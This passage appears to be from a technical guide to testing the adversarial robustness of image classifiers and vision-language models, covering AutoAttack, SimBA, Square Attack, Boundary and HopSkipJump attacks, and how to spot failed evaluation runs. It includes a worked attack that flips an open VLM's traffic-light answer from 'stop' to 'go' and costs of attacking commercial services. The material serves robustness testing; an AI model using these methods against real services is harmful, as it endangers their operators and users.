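Cross-entropy is sometimes slightly stronger than the margin loss. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD left 45.8 percent accuracy with cross-entropy and 46.8 percent with the margin loss. But a tester cannot know in advance whether cross-entropy will work well on a given network. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a defended CIFAR-10 network that had 89.5 percent accuracy under a cross-entropy attack and 0 percent under one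 based on logit differences.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would not depend on how well the tester tuned the attacks. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if none of them makes the model misclassify it.

| Part | Method | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss within the budget | 100 steps |
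| Auto-PGD with a logit ratio | Pushes towards nine rival classes in turn | 100 steps for each |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary | 100 steps for each of nine rivals |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and uses only the scores | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget and adds some momentum from the previous step. It checks progress at fixed points, which for a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

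The logit ratio fixes a remaining weakness of the margin loss, whose value still depends on the scale of the logits. In its untargeted form it is

−(correct logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For logits of 10, 7 and 2, with the first class correct, AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −3/8. Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change the loss. But the formula needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs at least four, so the standard AutoAttack does not fit a chart model that answers only "rising" or "falling". The plain margin loss is a good substitute for such a model, because PGD's sign step uses only the sign of each gradient component.

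The four parts fail on different models. On one CIFAR-10 network with 79.3 percent clean accuracy, FAB found no adversarial examples. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 40.0 percent with cross-entropy and 32.3 percent with the logit ratio, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.4 percent. All four together reduced it to 18.5 percent. A result like this suggests gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

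Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models without random components. The models' robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.0 percent, so their conjecture held up fairly well for that network.

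AutoAttack became the standard score on the RobustBench ranking. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the ranking covered more than 120 defence models and listed each one's best known robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack score. The two can differ because an attack designed for a particular defence may do better than AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test.

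### What the tester chooses, and signs of a failed run

Someone running plain PGD has to choose the loss, the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts. The loss seems to matter most. Croce and Hein found that, across 43 models, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss in the best fixed-step version lowered average robust accuracy by 4.4 points. Replacing the fixed step with Auto-PGD lowered it by only 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the loss.

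The steps have to be large or numerous enough to cross the allowed range. Ten steps of 0.1/255 cannot reach a limit of 4/255. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps when the limit is 8/255 and each step is one brightness level. They also suggest at least ten random starts.

They list several signs that an attack is not working properly:

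- Success does not reach 100 percent as the budget grows very large. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no model can beat guessing. With no limit at all, the attacker can swap in a picture of something else.
- Success falls when the budget rises, although the larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one did.
- One large step beats many small ones.
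- Doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate.
- Random noise or an attack without gradients flips images that the white-box attack missed. The comparison has to be made image by image, since averages can hide it.
- The loss for a single image does not improve over the run, which often means that the steps are too large.

A run can pass all these checks and still be too weak. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 90.6 percent with either loss, but Square Attack lowered it to 88.6 percent, so the matching results from the two losses did not show that Auto-PGD had found the network's lowest accuracy.

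### Open vision-language models

The same algorithms work on a vision-language model whose weights are public. If the answer is a single word, the tester can treat the vocabulary as a list of classes. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* does this with the open model PaliGemma 2, using an image of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" The loss is the logit of "stop" minus the logit of "go". After four steps of PGD, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after 20 by 13.7 to 5.6. The same method could also make the model answer "eject", a word the application's designers might not have planned for.

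This demonstration covers one image, and open-ended questions are harder to attack. *The Power of Decaying Steps*, a paper from February 2026, still describes white-box attacks on visual question answering as unsatisfactory compared with those on image classifiers.

Many of these attacks perturb the image to change the image encoder's output, without using the language model. The same perturbation can then be used for every question about that image. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, Banerjee and Saifuddin used this approach on six models to test whether it harms answers to questions about relations, such as whether a biscuit is to the left of a banana, more than answers to questions about single objects. They ran ten steps of PGD, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, to make the encoder's features for each image patch as different as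 possible from the clean ones.

Five of the models answered questions from GQA, a collection of 77,198 questions about 9,408 everyday photographs. SLADE, TeCoA and FARE are versions of LLaVA-1.5 whose encoders were trained to resist attacks. As a control, Banerjee and Saifuddin also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2/255, cut off at 4/255.

| Accuracy on GQA (%) | Object, clean | Object, PGD | Object, noise | Relation, clean | Relation, PGD | Relation, noise |
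|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.7 | 70.0 | 85.8 | 57.3 | 35.9 | 57.3 |
| Gemma-4 | 68.1 | 60.0 | 68.2 | 53.3 | 37.7 | 53.0 |
| SLADE | 85.6 | 76.6 | 85.5 | 57.4 | 48.2 | 57.4 |
| TeCoA | 74.6 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 46.5 | 45.0 | 46.5 |
| FARE | 78.8 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 50.2 | 47.8 | 50.2 |

LLaVA-1.5 lost 21.4 points on relation questions and 15.7 on object questions. Gemma-4 lost 15.5 and 8.1. The gap between question types could have arisen because relation questions come with more cluttered photographs, so Banerjee and Saifuddin repeated the LLaVA-1.5 test on 637 images that each had equal numbers of both types. The losses were 19.3 and 13.7 points, a difference of 5.6 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 9.7.

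Noise never caused a loss of more than a quarter of a point. It was a slightly weak control, because most of the noise was well below the limit to which PGD tends to push pixels, but that hardly explains such a large gap between noise and attack. The small losses of the three defended models are less convincing as evidence of robustness. FARE, for instance, trains the encoder to keep its output for a perturbed image close to its output for the clean one, and this attack tries to increase almost exactly that difference. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defence only with the kind of attack used in its training will probably overstate its robustness.

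The L2 results show one of the warning signs, because the attack with the larger budget lowered accuracy less. Banerjee and Saifuddin set the L2 budget to the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 4/255, which allows every perturbation the L-infinity budget allows, and more. Overall GQA accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 was 53.9 percent under the L2 attack and 42.8 percent under the L-infinity attack, and Gemma-4 showed the same pattern. Since the attack maximises the change in features and not the number of wrong answers, a larger budget could occasionally produce fewer wrong answers by chance. But a gap of 11 points more likely means that the L2 attack was too weak, perhaps because it had only ten steps.

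On MedXpertQA, a set of medical exam questions with images, the attack seemed to do much less harm. At 4/255, accuracy fell from 21.0 to 20.7 percent for LLaVA-1.5, from 26.9 to 25.5 percent for the medical model MedGemma-1, and from 37.8 to 30.6 percent for Gemma-4. The questions come with long written case histories, and the models scored only about as well with clean images as with no image, so perturbing the images could do little harm. On ReXVQA, where the questions are about chest X-rays, the same attack cut Gemma-4's accuracy from 76.4 to 17.4 percent. A tester should therefore measure accuracy without the image before concluding from a small loss that a model is robust.

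In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (August 2026), Zini, Addad and Kapusta also attacked only the encoder, but counted how often the model's description of a photograph changed. Their untargeted attack pushes the encoder's output away from that of the clean image. This distance and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so they started from a copy with a tiny amount of noise. The targeted attack pulls the output towards that of a second, randomly chosen photograph. They ran each attack for 50 steps on 1,000 images and used a small language model to judge whether two descriptions meant the same thing.

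| Attack success (%) | Untargeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Even the smallest of these budgets, 0.05, is about 13 brightness levels, and the largest is 51. Zini and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, which is doubtful given how often people notice changes of 16 levels. The untargeted rates would also be easier to interpret beside a noise control, because a judge can call two descriptions of the same photograph different.

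The targeted attack's success rate against Phi-3.5-Vision stays near 2 percent while the budget quadruples. Zini and colleagues describe the model as highly robust to this attack, but the result looks more like a failed run. Success has to rise eventually, because a large enough budget would let the attack turn the source photograph into the target photograph. The same model also gave a different description in at least 93 percent of the untargeted tests. The attack may have matched a layer of the encoder that has little influence on the description, since the models expose different layers and the attack had to be adapted to each. The small dip for Granite-Vision is within the variation between runs, but it still suggests that the attack was not using the larger budget. The published pseudocode clips pixels to the budget at each step but not to the valid range, which matters to anyone repeating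 the work.

The clearest advantage of attacking the encoder alone is that it takes less computation. The encoder holds between 1.6 and 18 percent of the parameters in these four models. On Qwen2.5-VL, an encoder attack took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. That failure is only weak evidence that whole-model attacks are harder, because they can use everything an encoder attack uses, and NVIDIA's example changed a one-word answer through a whole model in fewer than ten steps.

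## Testing with scores only: improving noise query by query

A company that sells access to an image classifier usually keeps the weights private, but its service may return a probability for each class. A score-based attack uses these probabilities to find changes to the image that make misclassification more likely.

### The basic loop

The attacker makes a change within the budget, submits the altered image, and reads the scores. If the margin has fallen, the attacker keeps the change and starts the next one from the altered image. Otherwise, the attacker undoes the change and tries another, but the rejected change still uses a query.

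Suppose a service sorts charts into "rising", "falling" and "flat", and gives a rising chart probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The margin, computed here from probabilities, is 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62. A short run might go like this:

| Query | "Rising" | "Falling" | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean chart) | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.62 | starting point |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.51 | kept |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.58 | rejected |
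| 4 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 | kept |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 | kept |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.53 | −0.09 | kept, label flips |

The image in query 3 has a smaller margin than the clean chart but a larger one than the image in query 2, so the attack goes back to the image in query 2 and tries a different perturbation.

This works only if the service returns scores with enough digits. If it rounds them to two decimal places, a change that lowers the margin by 0.001 will usually not show, so some defences alter the returned scores.

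### Estimating the gradient

One family of attacks reconstructs the missing gradient from scores and then uses it as a white-box attack would. The most direct way is finite differences, which means raising one pixel value slightly, lowering it by the same amount, and comparing the two margins:

slope for value i ≈ [M(x + h·e_i) − M(x − h·e_i)] / 2h.

Here M is the margin, h the size of the trial change, and e_i an array with a 1 at value i and zeros elsewhere. Each slope takes two queries. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a single gradient takes 301,056 queries, and a 20-step PGD attack would take about six million. When Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) attacked Google's image-labelling service in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 images, so one gradient would have cost about $450.

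The trial change h also has to be large enough to remain after the image is saved. In an 8-bit file, rounding would undo any h below half a brightness level and make every slope zero.

It is much cheaper to change all the pixels at once in random directions. The attack draws m random arrays u_1 to u_m, with values from a standard normal distribution, and computes

gradient ≈ (1/m) × Σ { [M(x + σu_i) − M(x − σu_i)] / 2σ } × u_i,

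where σ sets the size of the trial changes. The part in curly brackets is the slope along one random direction. Multiplying each direction by its slope gives more weight to directions that affect the margin strongly, and the attack then moves against the result. This takes 2m queries whatever the size of the image.

The estimate is very rough. If the margin is nearly linear close to the image, a step along the estimate lowers it by about √(m/(m + n)) times as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient, where m is the number of directions and n is the number of pixel values. For 50 directions and 150,528 values, this ratio is 1.8 percent. Reaching half the true gradient's effect would take about 50,000 directions, or 100,000 queries.

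*Prior Convictions* (2018) reduces the number of queries by using what an attacker can guess about the gradient in advance. It proves that a standard least-squares estimator covers the best earlier attacks and is, in a certain sense, optimal without such guesses. But gradients at two similar images tend to be similar, so an attack can reuse its estimate at the next step. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so the attack can estimate a single value for a whole block of pixels. With blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, a 224 × 224 colour image has 9,408 values to estimate. Fifty directions then achieve about 7 percent instead of 1.8, although only for the part of the gradient that is constant within each block.

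The attack in *Prior Convictions* is known as Bandits, after a class of methods that learn from the result of one choice at a time. It improved on the best earlier attacks by a factor of two to six in success rate and query efficiency. Like other attacks that estimate gradients, it can fail when a defence makes the scores barely change in response to small changes in the image.

### SimBA

Random search tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack, without using a gradient. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, places two of the best-known attacks, SimBA and Square Attack, in this family.

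SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), by Guo and colleagues, picks a random direction from a fixed set and adds a small step in that direction. It keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, it discards the direction. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average because adding the step often works.

SimBA's directions all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and it never uses one twice, so its steps cannot cancel out. After T accepted steps of size s, the perturbation therefore has an L2 norm of s × √T. With a step size of 0.2, the norm is 2 after 100 accepted steps and 4 after 400.

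In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. A step of 0.2 changes that value by 51 brightness levels, which produces scattered specks. Another version uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of waves, and changes only the low-frequency waves, which vary smoothly across the image. These smooth changes are more likely to lower the correct class's probability. For an ImageNet photograph and the network ResNet-50, adding or subtracting the step lowered it for 98 percent of the wave directions but only 73 percent of the single-value directions.

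Guo and colleagues tested both versions of SimBA on 1,000 photographs. The median number of queries was 944 with single values and 582 with waves, but the wave version failed on slightly more images. The averages were 1,665 and 1,283, compared with 5,251 for Bandits, which succeeded less often. Against Google's service, where success meant removing the original top three labels, SimBA succeeded on about 70 percent of 50 images within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50.

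SimBA wastes queries on charts with white backgrounds. It always tries increasing a pixel's value first, but a white pixel cannot get brighter, so clipping returns the image unchanged. A tester can avoid these queries by checking whether the clipped image differs from the previous one before submitting it.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, point out another weakness of SimBA, which is that it cannot undo a poor step later. Their own attack can overwrite any earlier change. With an L-infinity budget, it works as follows:

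1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by the full budget, at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the whole square to either the clean value plus the budget or the clean value minus the budget.
3. Clip to the valid range and submit the image. Keep the square if the margin falls.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label flips or the queries run out.

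Every pixel therefore uses the whole budget, apart from those that clipping holds back.

The first squares cover 5 percent of the image. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves that area eight times. For a 224 × 224 image, the sides are:

| Queries | Side of the square (pixels) |
|---|---|
| up to 10 | 50 |
| 10 to 50 | 35 |
| 50 to 200 | 25 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 18 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 13 |
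| 2,000 to 4,000 | 9 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 6 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 4 |
| after 8,000 | 3 |

The stripes are a guess made without feedback from the model, so overwriting 2,500 pixels at once destroys little useful noise at first. Later, most of the noise already pushes towards a wrong answer, and a large square would destroy more useful noise than it adds, but small squares can still correct local mistakes. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare the schedule of square sizes to the shrinking step size of a gradient attack.

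Square changes work well against convolutional networks, which scan an image through small square windows. A change affects a window most when it fills the whole window. For windows of 3 × 3 pixels, a 10 × 10 square fills 8 × 8 = 64 of them. A 5 × 20 rectangle has the same area but fills only 3 × 18 = 54, and a line one pixel wide fills none.

On ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05, about 13 brightness levels, Square Attack took 73 queries on average. It took 401 when it changed the same number of pixels at random places with independent signs, and Bandits took 727. On VGG-16, the median for Square Attack was a single query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

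Square Attack can also expose gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it with an L2 budget of 2 on MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity perturbations. For L2 budgets, the attack moves part of the perturbation from one square to another, keeping the perturbation's total length the same. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 16.7 percent, compared with 59.8 percent for PGD with 100 random starts and 80.1 percent for Bandits. Like Square Attack, SimBA uses no gradient, but it left accuracy at 87.6 percent, probably because its small steps barely change the scores where they are nearly flat, whereas Square Attack makes larger jumps.

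### Which score to lower

Square Attack normally lowers the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival, while SimBA lowers only the probability of the correct class. With many classes, these goals can conflict. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.80, its strongest rival has 0.18, and hundreds of others share the rest. One change moves 0.02 from the correct class to the weak classes, and another moves 0.015 from the correct class to the rival. The first is better by SimBA's measure, but it lowers the margin by only 0.02, while the second lowers it by 0.03.

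Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this problem class drift. To fix it, they run the attack as usual for a few steps, pick the wrong class with the highest probability at that point, and try to raise that class's probability from then on. They tested it on 100 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 8/255 and up to 10,000 iterations (5,000 for Bandits). To create the problem in Square Attack, they replaced its margin loss with cross-entropy, which depends only on the correct class's probability.

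| Success (%) | Usual attack | Opportunistic target | Target known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, ResNet-50 | 43 | 70 | 70 |
| SimBA, ViT-B/16 | 46 | 52 | 51 |
| Square Attack with cross-entropy, ResNet-50 | 81 | 94 | 95 |
| Bandits, ResNet-50 | 25 | 24 | 25 |

The target known in advance is the class that the usual attack reached with the same random seed, which a real attacker could not know. Choosing the leading class after a few steps worked about as well. On easier networks the gains were small, and Square Attack succeeded on every image with or without a target. Tariolle and Yger think Bandits gained nothing because gradient estimation already gives it a direction. The evidence for this is weak, since Bandits failed on about three quarters of the ResNet-50 images whichever objective it used.

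Adding an opportunistic target did not improve Square Attack with its normal margin loss. In a longer test of 15,000 iterations on ResNet-50, this version succeeded on 98.7 percent of images with or without a target, while the cross-entropy version rose from 85.0 to 98.0 percent with one. The margin loss already includes the score of the highest-scoring wrong class, and that class can change at every query, so an opportunistic target is mostly a substitute for the margin loss.

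When a service returns every class's probability, it is simpler to use the margin loss from the start than to use the substitute. Tariolle and Yger argue that the substitute is still useful because the margin loss needs logits, which many services do not return. But an attacker can compute the logit margin from the probabilities, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities.

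Attacks aimed at a badly chosen class do worse than attacks with no target. When Tariolle and Yger picked a wrong class at random, success on ResNet-50 fell to 14 percent for SimBA and 53 percent for Square Attack with cross-entropy. Most of the 999 wrong classes start with scores far below the top, and the attack has to raise the chosen one above all the others. Targeting the clean image's second-ranked class from the start worked almost as well as the opportunistic method. With SimBA's small steps, that class remained the highest-scoring wrong class in every run, whereas Square Attack's larger changes often put another wrong class above it.

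Targeting also made no significant difference on two networks trained to resist perturbations. SimBA succeeded on 22 to 28 percent of images and Square Attack on 56 to 70 percent, whatever the objective. This seems to be because few images are moderately hard to attack on these networks. On the robust ResNet-50, most of the 50 images either changed class within 100 iterations or never did, and only nine or ten took between 100 and 5,000. A better target saves time on moderately hard images, but easy images don't need it, and it can't help when no adversarial example exists within the budget.

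A chart classifier with only two classes cannot drift, because any probability that "rising" loses goes to "falling". Lowering the correct class's probability is therefore the same as lowering the margin.

### Learning from earlier queries

SimBA and Square Attack use each score to accept or reject one change, then discard the score. Two methods from 2026 store the scores and use them to choose later queries.

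*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduces RIBA, an attack that trains a separate small network for each image to predict how well a perturbation will work. Between queries, RIBA uses this network to improve the probability distribution from which it draws the next perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it took 107 queries on average, compared with 147 for Square Attack and 233 for SimBA.

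RIBA's results on ImageNet were mixed. With a budget of 0.05, it took slightly more queries on average than Square Attack on Inception-v3 (239 against 221) and clearly more on ViT-B/16 (311 against 204), although its median on ViT-B/16 was lower. Krone and colleagues argue that RIBA is better on difficult images, because it averaged 2,069 queries on the hardest 5 percent for Inception-v3, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack. But RIBA failed on four more of the 1,000 images than Square Attack did, and the paper's averages leave out failures. Counting those four at the 10,000-query limit would add at least 630 queries to RIBA's average for the hardest images and close most of the gap.

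RIBA's choice of score matters more than its lead over Square Attack. It averaged 107 queries with a margin computed from the logarithms of the probabilities, and 579 with one computed from the plain probabilities. When a model is very confident, the rival class's probability might double from 0.00001 to 0.00002, which hardly changes the plain margin but changes the logarithmic one by 0.69. The size of the score matters because RIBA trains a network to predict it. An attack that only accepts or rejects changes just compares two margins. For a two-class model, taking logarithms doesn't change which margin is larger, so it would make no difference to such an attack apart from rounding.

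*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and tracks the model's uncertainty. GRAPE uses a few queries to refine its estimate of the local gradient, then moves in the direction with the largest expected improvement. It took an average of 216 queries on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10, compared with 719 and 1,123 for the best competing Bayesian method.

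The paper does not compare GRAPE with Square Attack or SimBA, and it uses very large budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.2 (51 brightness levels) on CIFAR-10. Krone and colleagues tested Square Attack on CIFAR-10 against a network of the same type, and it took 147 queries with a budget of only 8 levels. The comparison is rough because the two networks were trained separately, but it gives a tester no reason to prefer GRAPE.

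### Searches that use visible changes

The same loop works for plainly visible changes. A norm of the pixel changes is a poor measure of size for these, so the tester needs another rule for what counts as a fair change.

In *STROKE* (2026), Gupta, Pandya and colleagues draw thin coloured rectangles, called strokes, on an image. Their attack tries 25 random strokes, keeps the best one, and repeats until the strokes cover a set share of the image, nominally 1 or 2 percent. It then tries to replace the strokes one at a time with better ones. Two percent of a 224 × 224 image fits about 21 strokes of 24 × 2 pixels. The attack fooled ResNet-50 on 98.4 percent of images within 10,000 queries. At 1 percent, with slightly shorter strokes, the replacement stage raised success from 64.0 to 84.6 percent.

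STROKE attacks a batch of images together and stops adding strokes when their average coverage reaches 2 percent. Easy images drop out after a few strokes and keep the average down, so difficult images can exceed 2 percent. A tester who needs a strict limit for each image would have to check each one separately.

STROKE also succeeded on every image against a ResNet-50 trained to resist L-infinity changes of 4/255, using an average of 243 queries. This is consistent with the network's robustness to small changes, because a stroke can change a pixel by the full brightness range.

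*VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, a commercial model that returns structured decisions instead of free text. Jev can give the probability that a statement is true, a probability for each option in a list, a score, or a box around an object. The benchmark has 800 images with four questions each. Its attacks add misleading text or false evidence such as arrows and icons, highlight the wrong object, or rotate and distort the image. An attack must leave the correct answer unchanged. To guard against random variation in the model's output, it must also produce a wrong answer at least twice in up to three tries.

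Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, let a language model suggest edits to the background, the weather or an object's material, and an image editor carries them out. The three searches use different feedback:

| Search | Type of output | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| STROKE | class label | probability of the original class, or of the target class |
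| VisualJevBench | true or false | probability of the wrong answer |
| VisualJevBench | choice from a list | 1 minus the probability of the correct option |
| VisualJevBench | score | distance from the middle of the accepted range, from 0 at the middle to 1 at the edge or beyond |
| VisualJevBench | box | 1 minus the overlap with the correct box |
| Song and colleagues | class label | margin |

In tests by Zeng and colleagues, most of the benefit of searching came from the numerical scores. Fixed manipulations with no search changed 36.1 percent of Jev's correct answers, averaged over the four question types. The full search changed 50.75 percent, with an average of 7.2 queries per image. Without the scores, the search changed only 38.63 percent and used 13.6 queries.

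This attack needs few queries because it chooses among a limited number of settings, such as font size and rotation angle, each of which changes the image a lot. Square Attack has to find a pattern of changes across thousands of pixels, and a person might not notice that pattern, so the low query count does not make this attack more efficient than Square Attack.

### Counting queries

Many papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only, which favours attacks that fail on difficult images. In a test with an L2 budget on Inception-v3, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured an average of 651 queries for the wave version of SimBA and 1,100 for Square Attack, which makes SimBA look faster. But SimBA failed on 35.5 percent of the images and Square Attack on 7.1 percent. On the images where SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack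 352.

In an extreme case from Song and colleagues, an older attack called AdvFlow averaged 18 queries on ResNet-50, but that average covers only the 18.6 percent of images on which it succeeded within the 100-query limit. Counting each failure as 100 queries raises the average to about 85.

Medians over successes have the same flaw. In Tariolle and Yger's 15,000-iteration test, adding the opportunistic target to Square Attack with cross-entropy clearly improved the attack, which solved another 13 percent of the images. Those images took many iterations, so the median rose from 335 to 756.

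Counting each failure as having used the full query limit is fairer, but it makes the average number of queries depend on that limit. For STROKE at 1 percent coverage on ResNet-50, raising the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 increased the average from 1,045 to 1,469, while success rose only from 90.0 to 92.8 percent. A curve showing the share of all images solved after each number of queries avoids both problems. Readers can also use it to find the success rate at their own service's limit.

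An attack can use more than one query per iteration. Square Attack uses one, but SimBA uses up to two, so the 10,000 iterations that Tariolle and Yger allowed came to roughly 14,000 to 15,000 queries. Counting calls to the model can also understate the number of images tested when they are sent in batches. Krone and colleagues report that RIBA needed only 13 calls when it submitted 64 images at a time, but those calls contained 832 images, compared with 107 when it submitted them one by one. Batches save time, but a service that charges per image would bill for all 832.

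A test that stops too early can make a model look robust when the attack only needed more iterations. SimBA with an opportunistic target fooled ResNet-50 on 70 percent of images within 10,000 iterations and on 85 percent within 15,000, so its success rate was still rising at 10,000.

Square Attack needs its query limit before it starts, because the limit determines when the squares shrink. Just before query 1,000, the squares are still 18 pixels wide in a run planned for 10,000 queries, but only 3 pixels wide in a run planned for 1,000. Stopping the longer run at query 1,000 will therefore probably underestimate what the attack could do with 1,000 queries.

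## Testing systems that return no scores

Many commercial services return only a label or a sentence, so an attacker who starts from the clean image gets no sign of progress until the answer changes. The attacker can instead start from an image that the system already gets wrong and gradually make it more like the clean one, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and submit only the finished image.

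### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first label-only attack that worked on deep networks for ordinary photographs. To cause any error, their Boundary Attack starts from random pixels that the model mislabels. To cause a particular error, it starts from any image that the model assigns to the wanted class. It then repeats two moves:

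1. Add random noise, and adjust the result so that its L2 distance from the clean image stays the same. If the model now gives the correct label, undo the change.
2. Move a small fraction of the remaining distance towards the clean image. Keep the move if the label is still wrong.

The attack adjusts the size of both its random sideways steps and its steps towards the clean image as it runs. A smooth boundary is nearly flat close up, so about half of the sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them. It stops when the step towards the clean image has shrunk almost to zero.

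The Boundary Attack produces perturbations about as small as those from white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the typical change per pixel value was 0.08 brightness levels, compared with 0.12 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, though an 8-bit file could not store changes that small. But the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image, which would cost $1,800 at Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 images.

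An attacker who only needs the image to look right to people can stop much earlier. In one example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people saw only a cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models that recognised brands and celebrities, using only the name each model returned. Most of the perturbations had a typical size of 8 to 25 brightness levels, far larger than those needed to fool the ImageNet networks. The researchers chose the images themselves and reported no success rate, so the test shows only that the attack can work on a commercial service.

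A label-only attack is also a useful check for gradient masking. Defensive distillation, an early defence, cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100 percent to 0.5 percent by making the gradients vanish. The Boundary Attack still fooled the defended networks. Its perturbations were 8 percent larger than on undefended networks for MNIST and about 50 percent larger for CIFAR-10.

### HopSkipJump

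The Boundary Attack learns almost nothing from the steps it undoes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use every answer to work out which way the boundary faces. Their attack repeats these steps:

1. Search the straight line between the current misclassified image and the clean one for a point just across the boundary.
2. Submit many copies of that image, each with a tiny random change, and use the answers to estimate the direction that leads away from the boundary.
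3. Step in that direction. The first attempt is the remaining distance to the clean image divided by the square root of the round number. If the model labels the result correctly, halve the step and try again.

The third step moves farther into the misclassified region, so the next search approaches the boundary from a different angle and usually reaches it closer to the clean image.

The search in step 1 is a bisection. Suppose the clean chart is rising and the attack starts from a falling chart. A blend of 0 is the clean chart, a blend of 1 is the falling one, and a blend of 0.5 shows both lines at half strength. If the model switches its answer at 0.3, ten queries give:

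| Query | Blend tested | Answer | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | falling | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | rising | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | falling | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | falling | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.2813 | rising | 0.2813 and 0.3125 |
| 6 | 0.2969 | rising | 0.2969 and 0.3125 |
| 7 | 0.3047 | falling | 0.2969 and 0.3047 |
| 8 | 0.3008 | falling | 0.2969 and 0.3008 |
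| 9 | 0.2988 | rising | 0.2988 and 0.3008 |
| 10 | 0.2998 | rising | 0.2998 and 0.3008 |

Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. A pixel that is black in one chart and white in the other varies by 255 levels along the line, so the final interval covers only a quarter of a level. The attack keeps the upper end, 0.3008, where the answer is still "falling". With the published settings, the search is finer and takes 26 queries for a 224 × 224 colour image.

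For step 2, the attack draws B random directions u_1 to u_B, all of length 1, and computes

direction ≈ Σ (a_i − ā) × u_i,

where a_i is +1 if the model misclassifies the copy changed along u_i and −1 if it does not, and ā is the average of these answers. Subtracting the average corrects for the starting point, which is slightly on the wrong side. B is 100 in the first round and grows with the square root of the round number.

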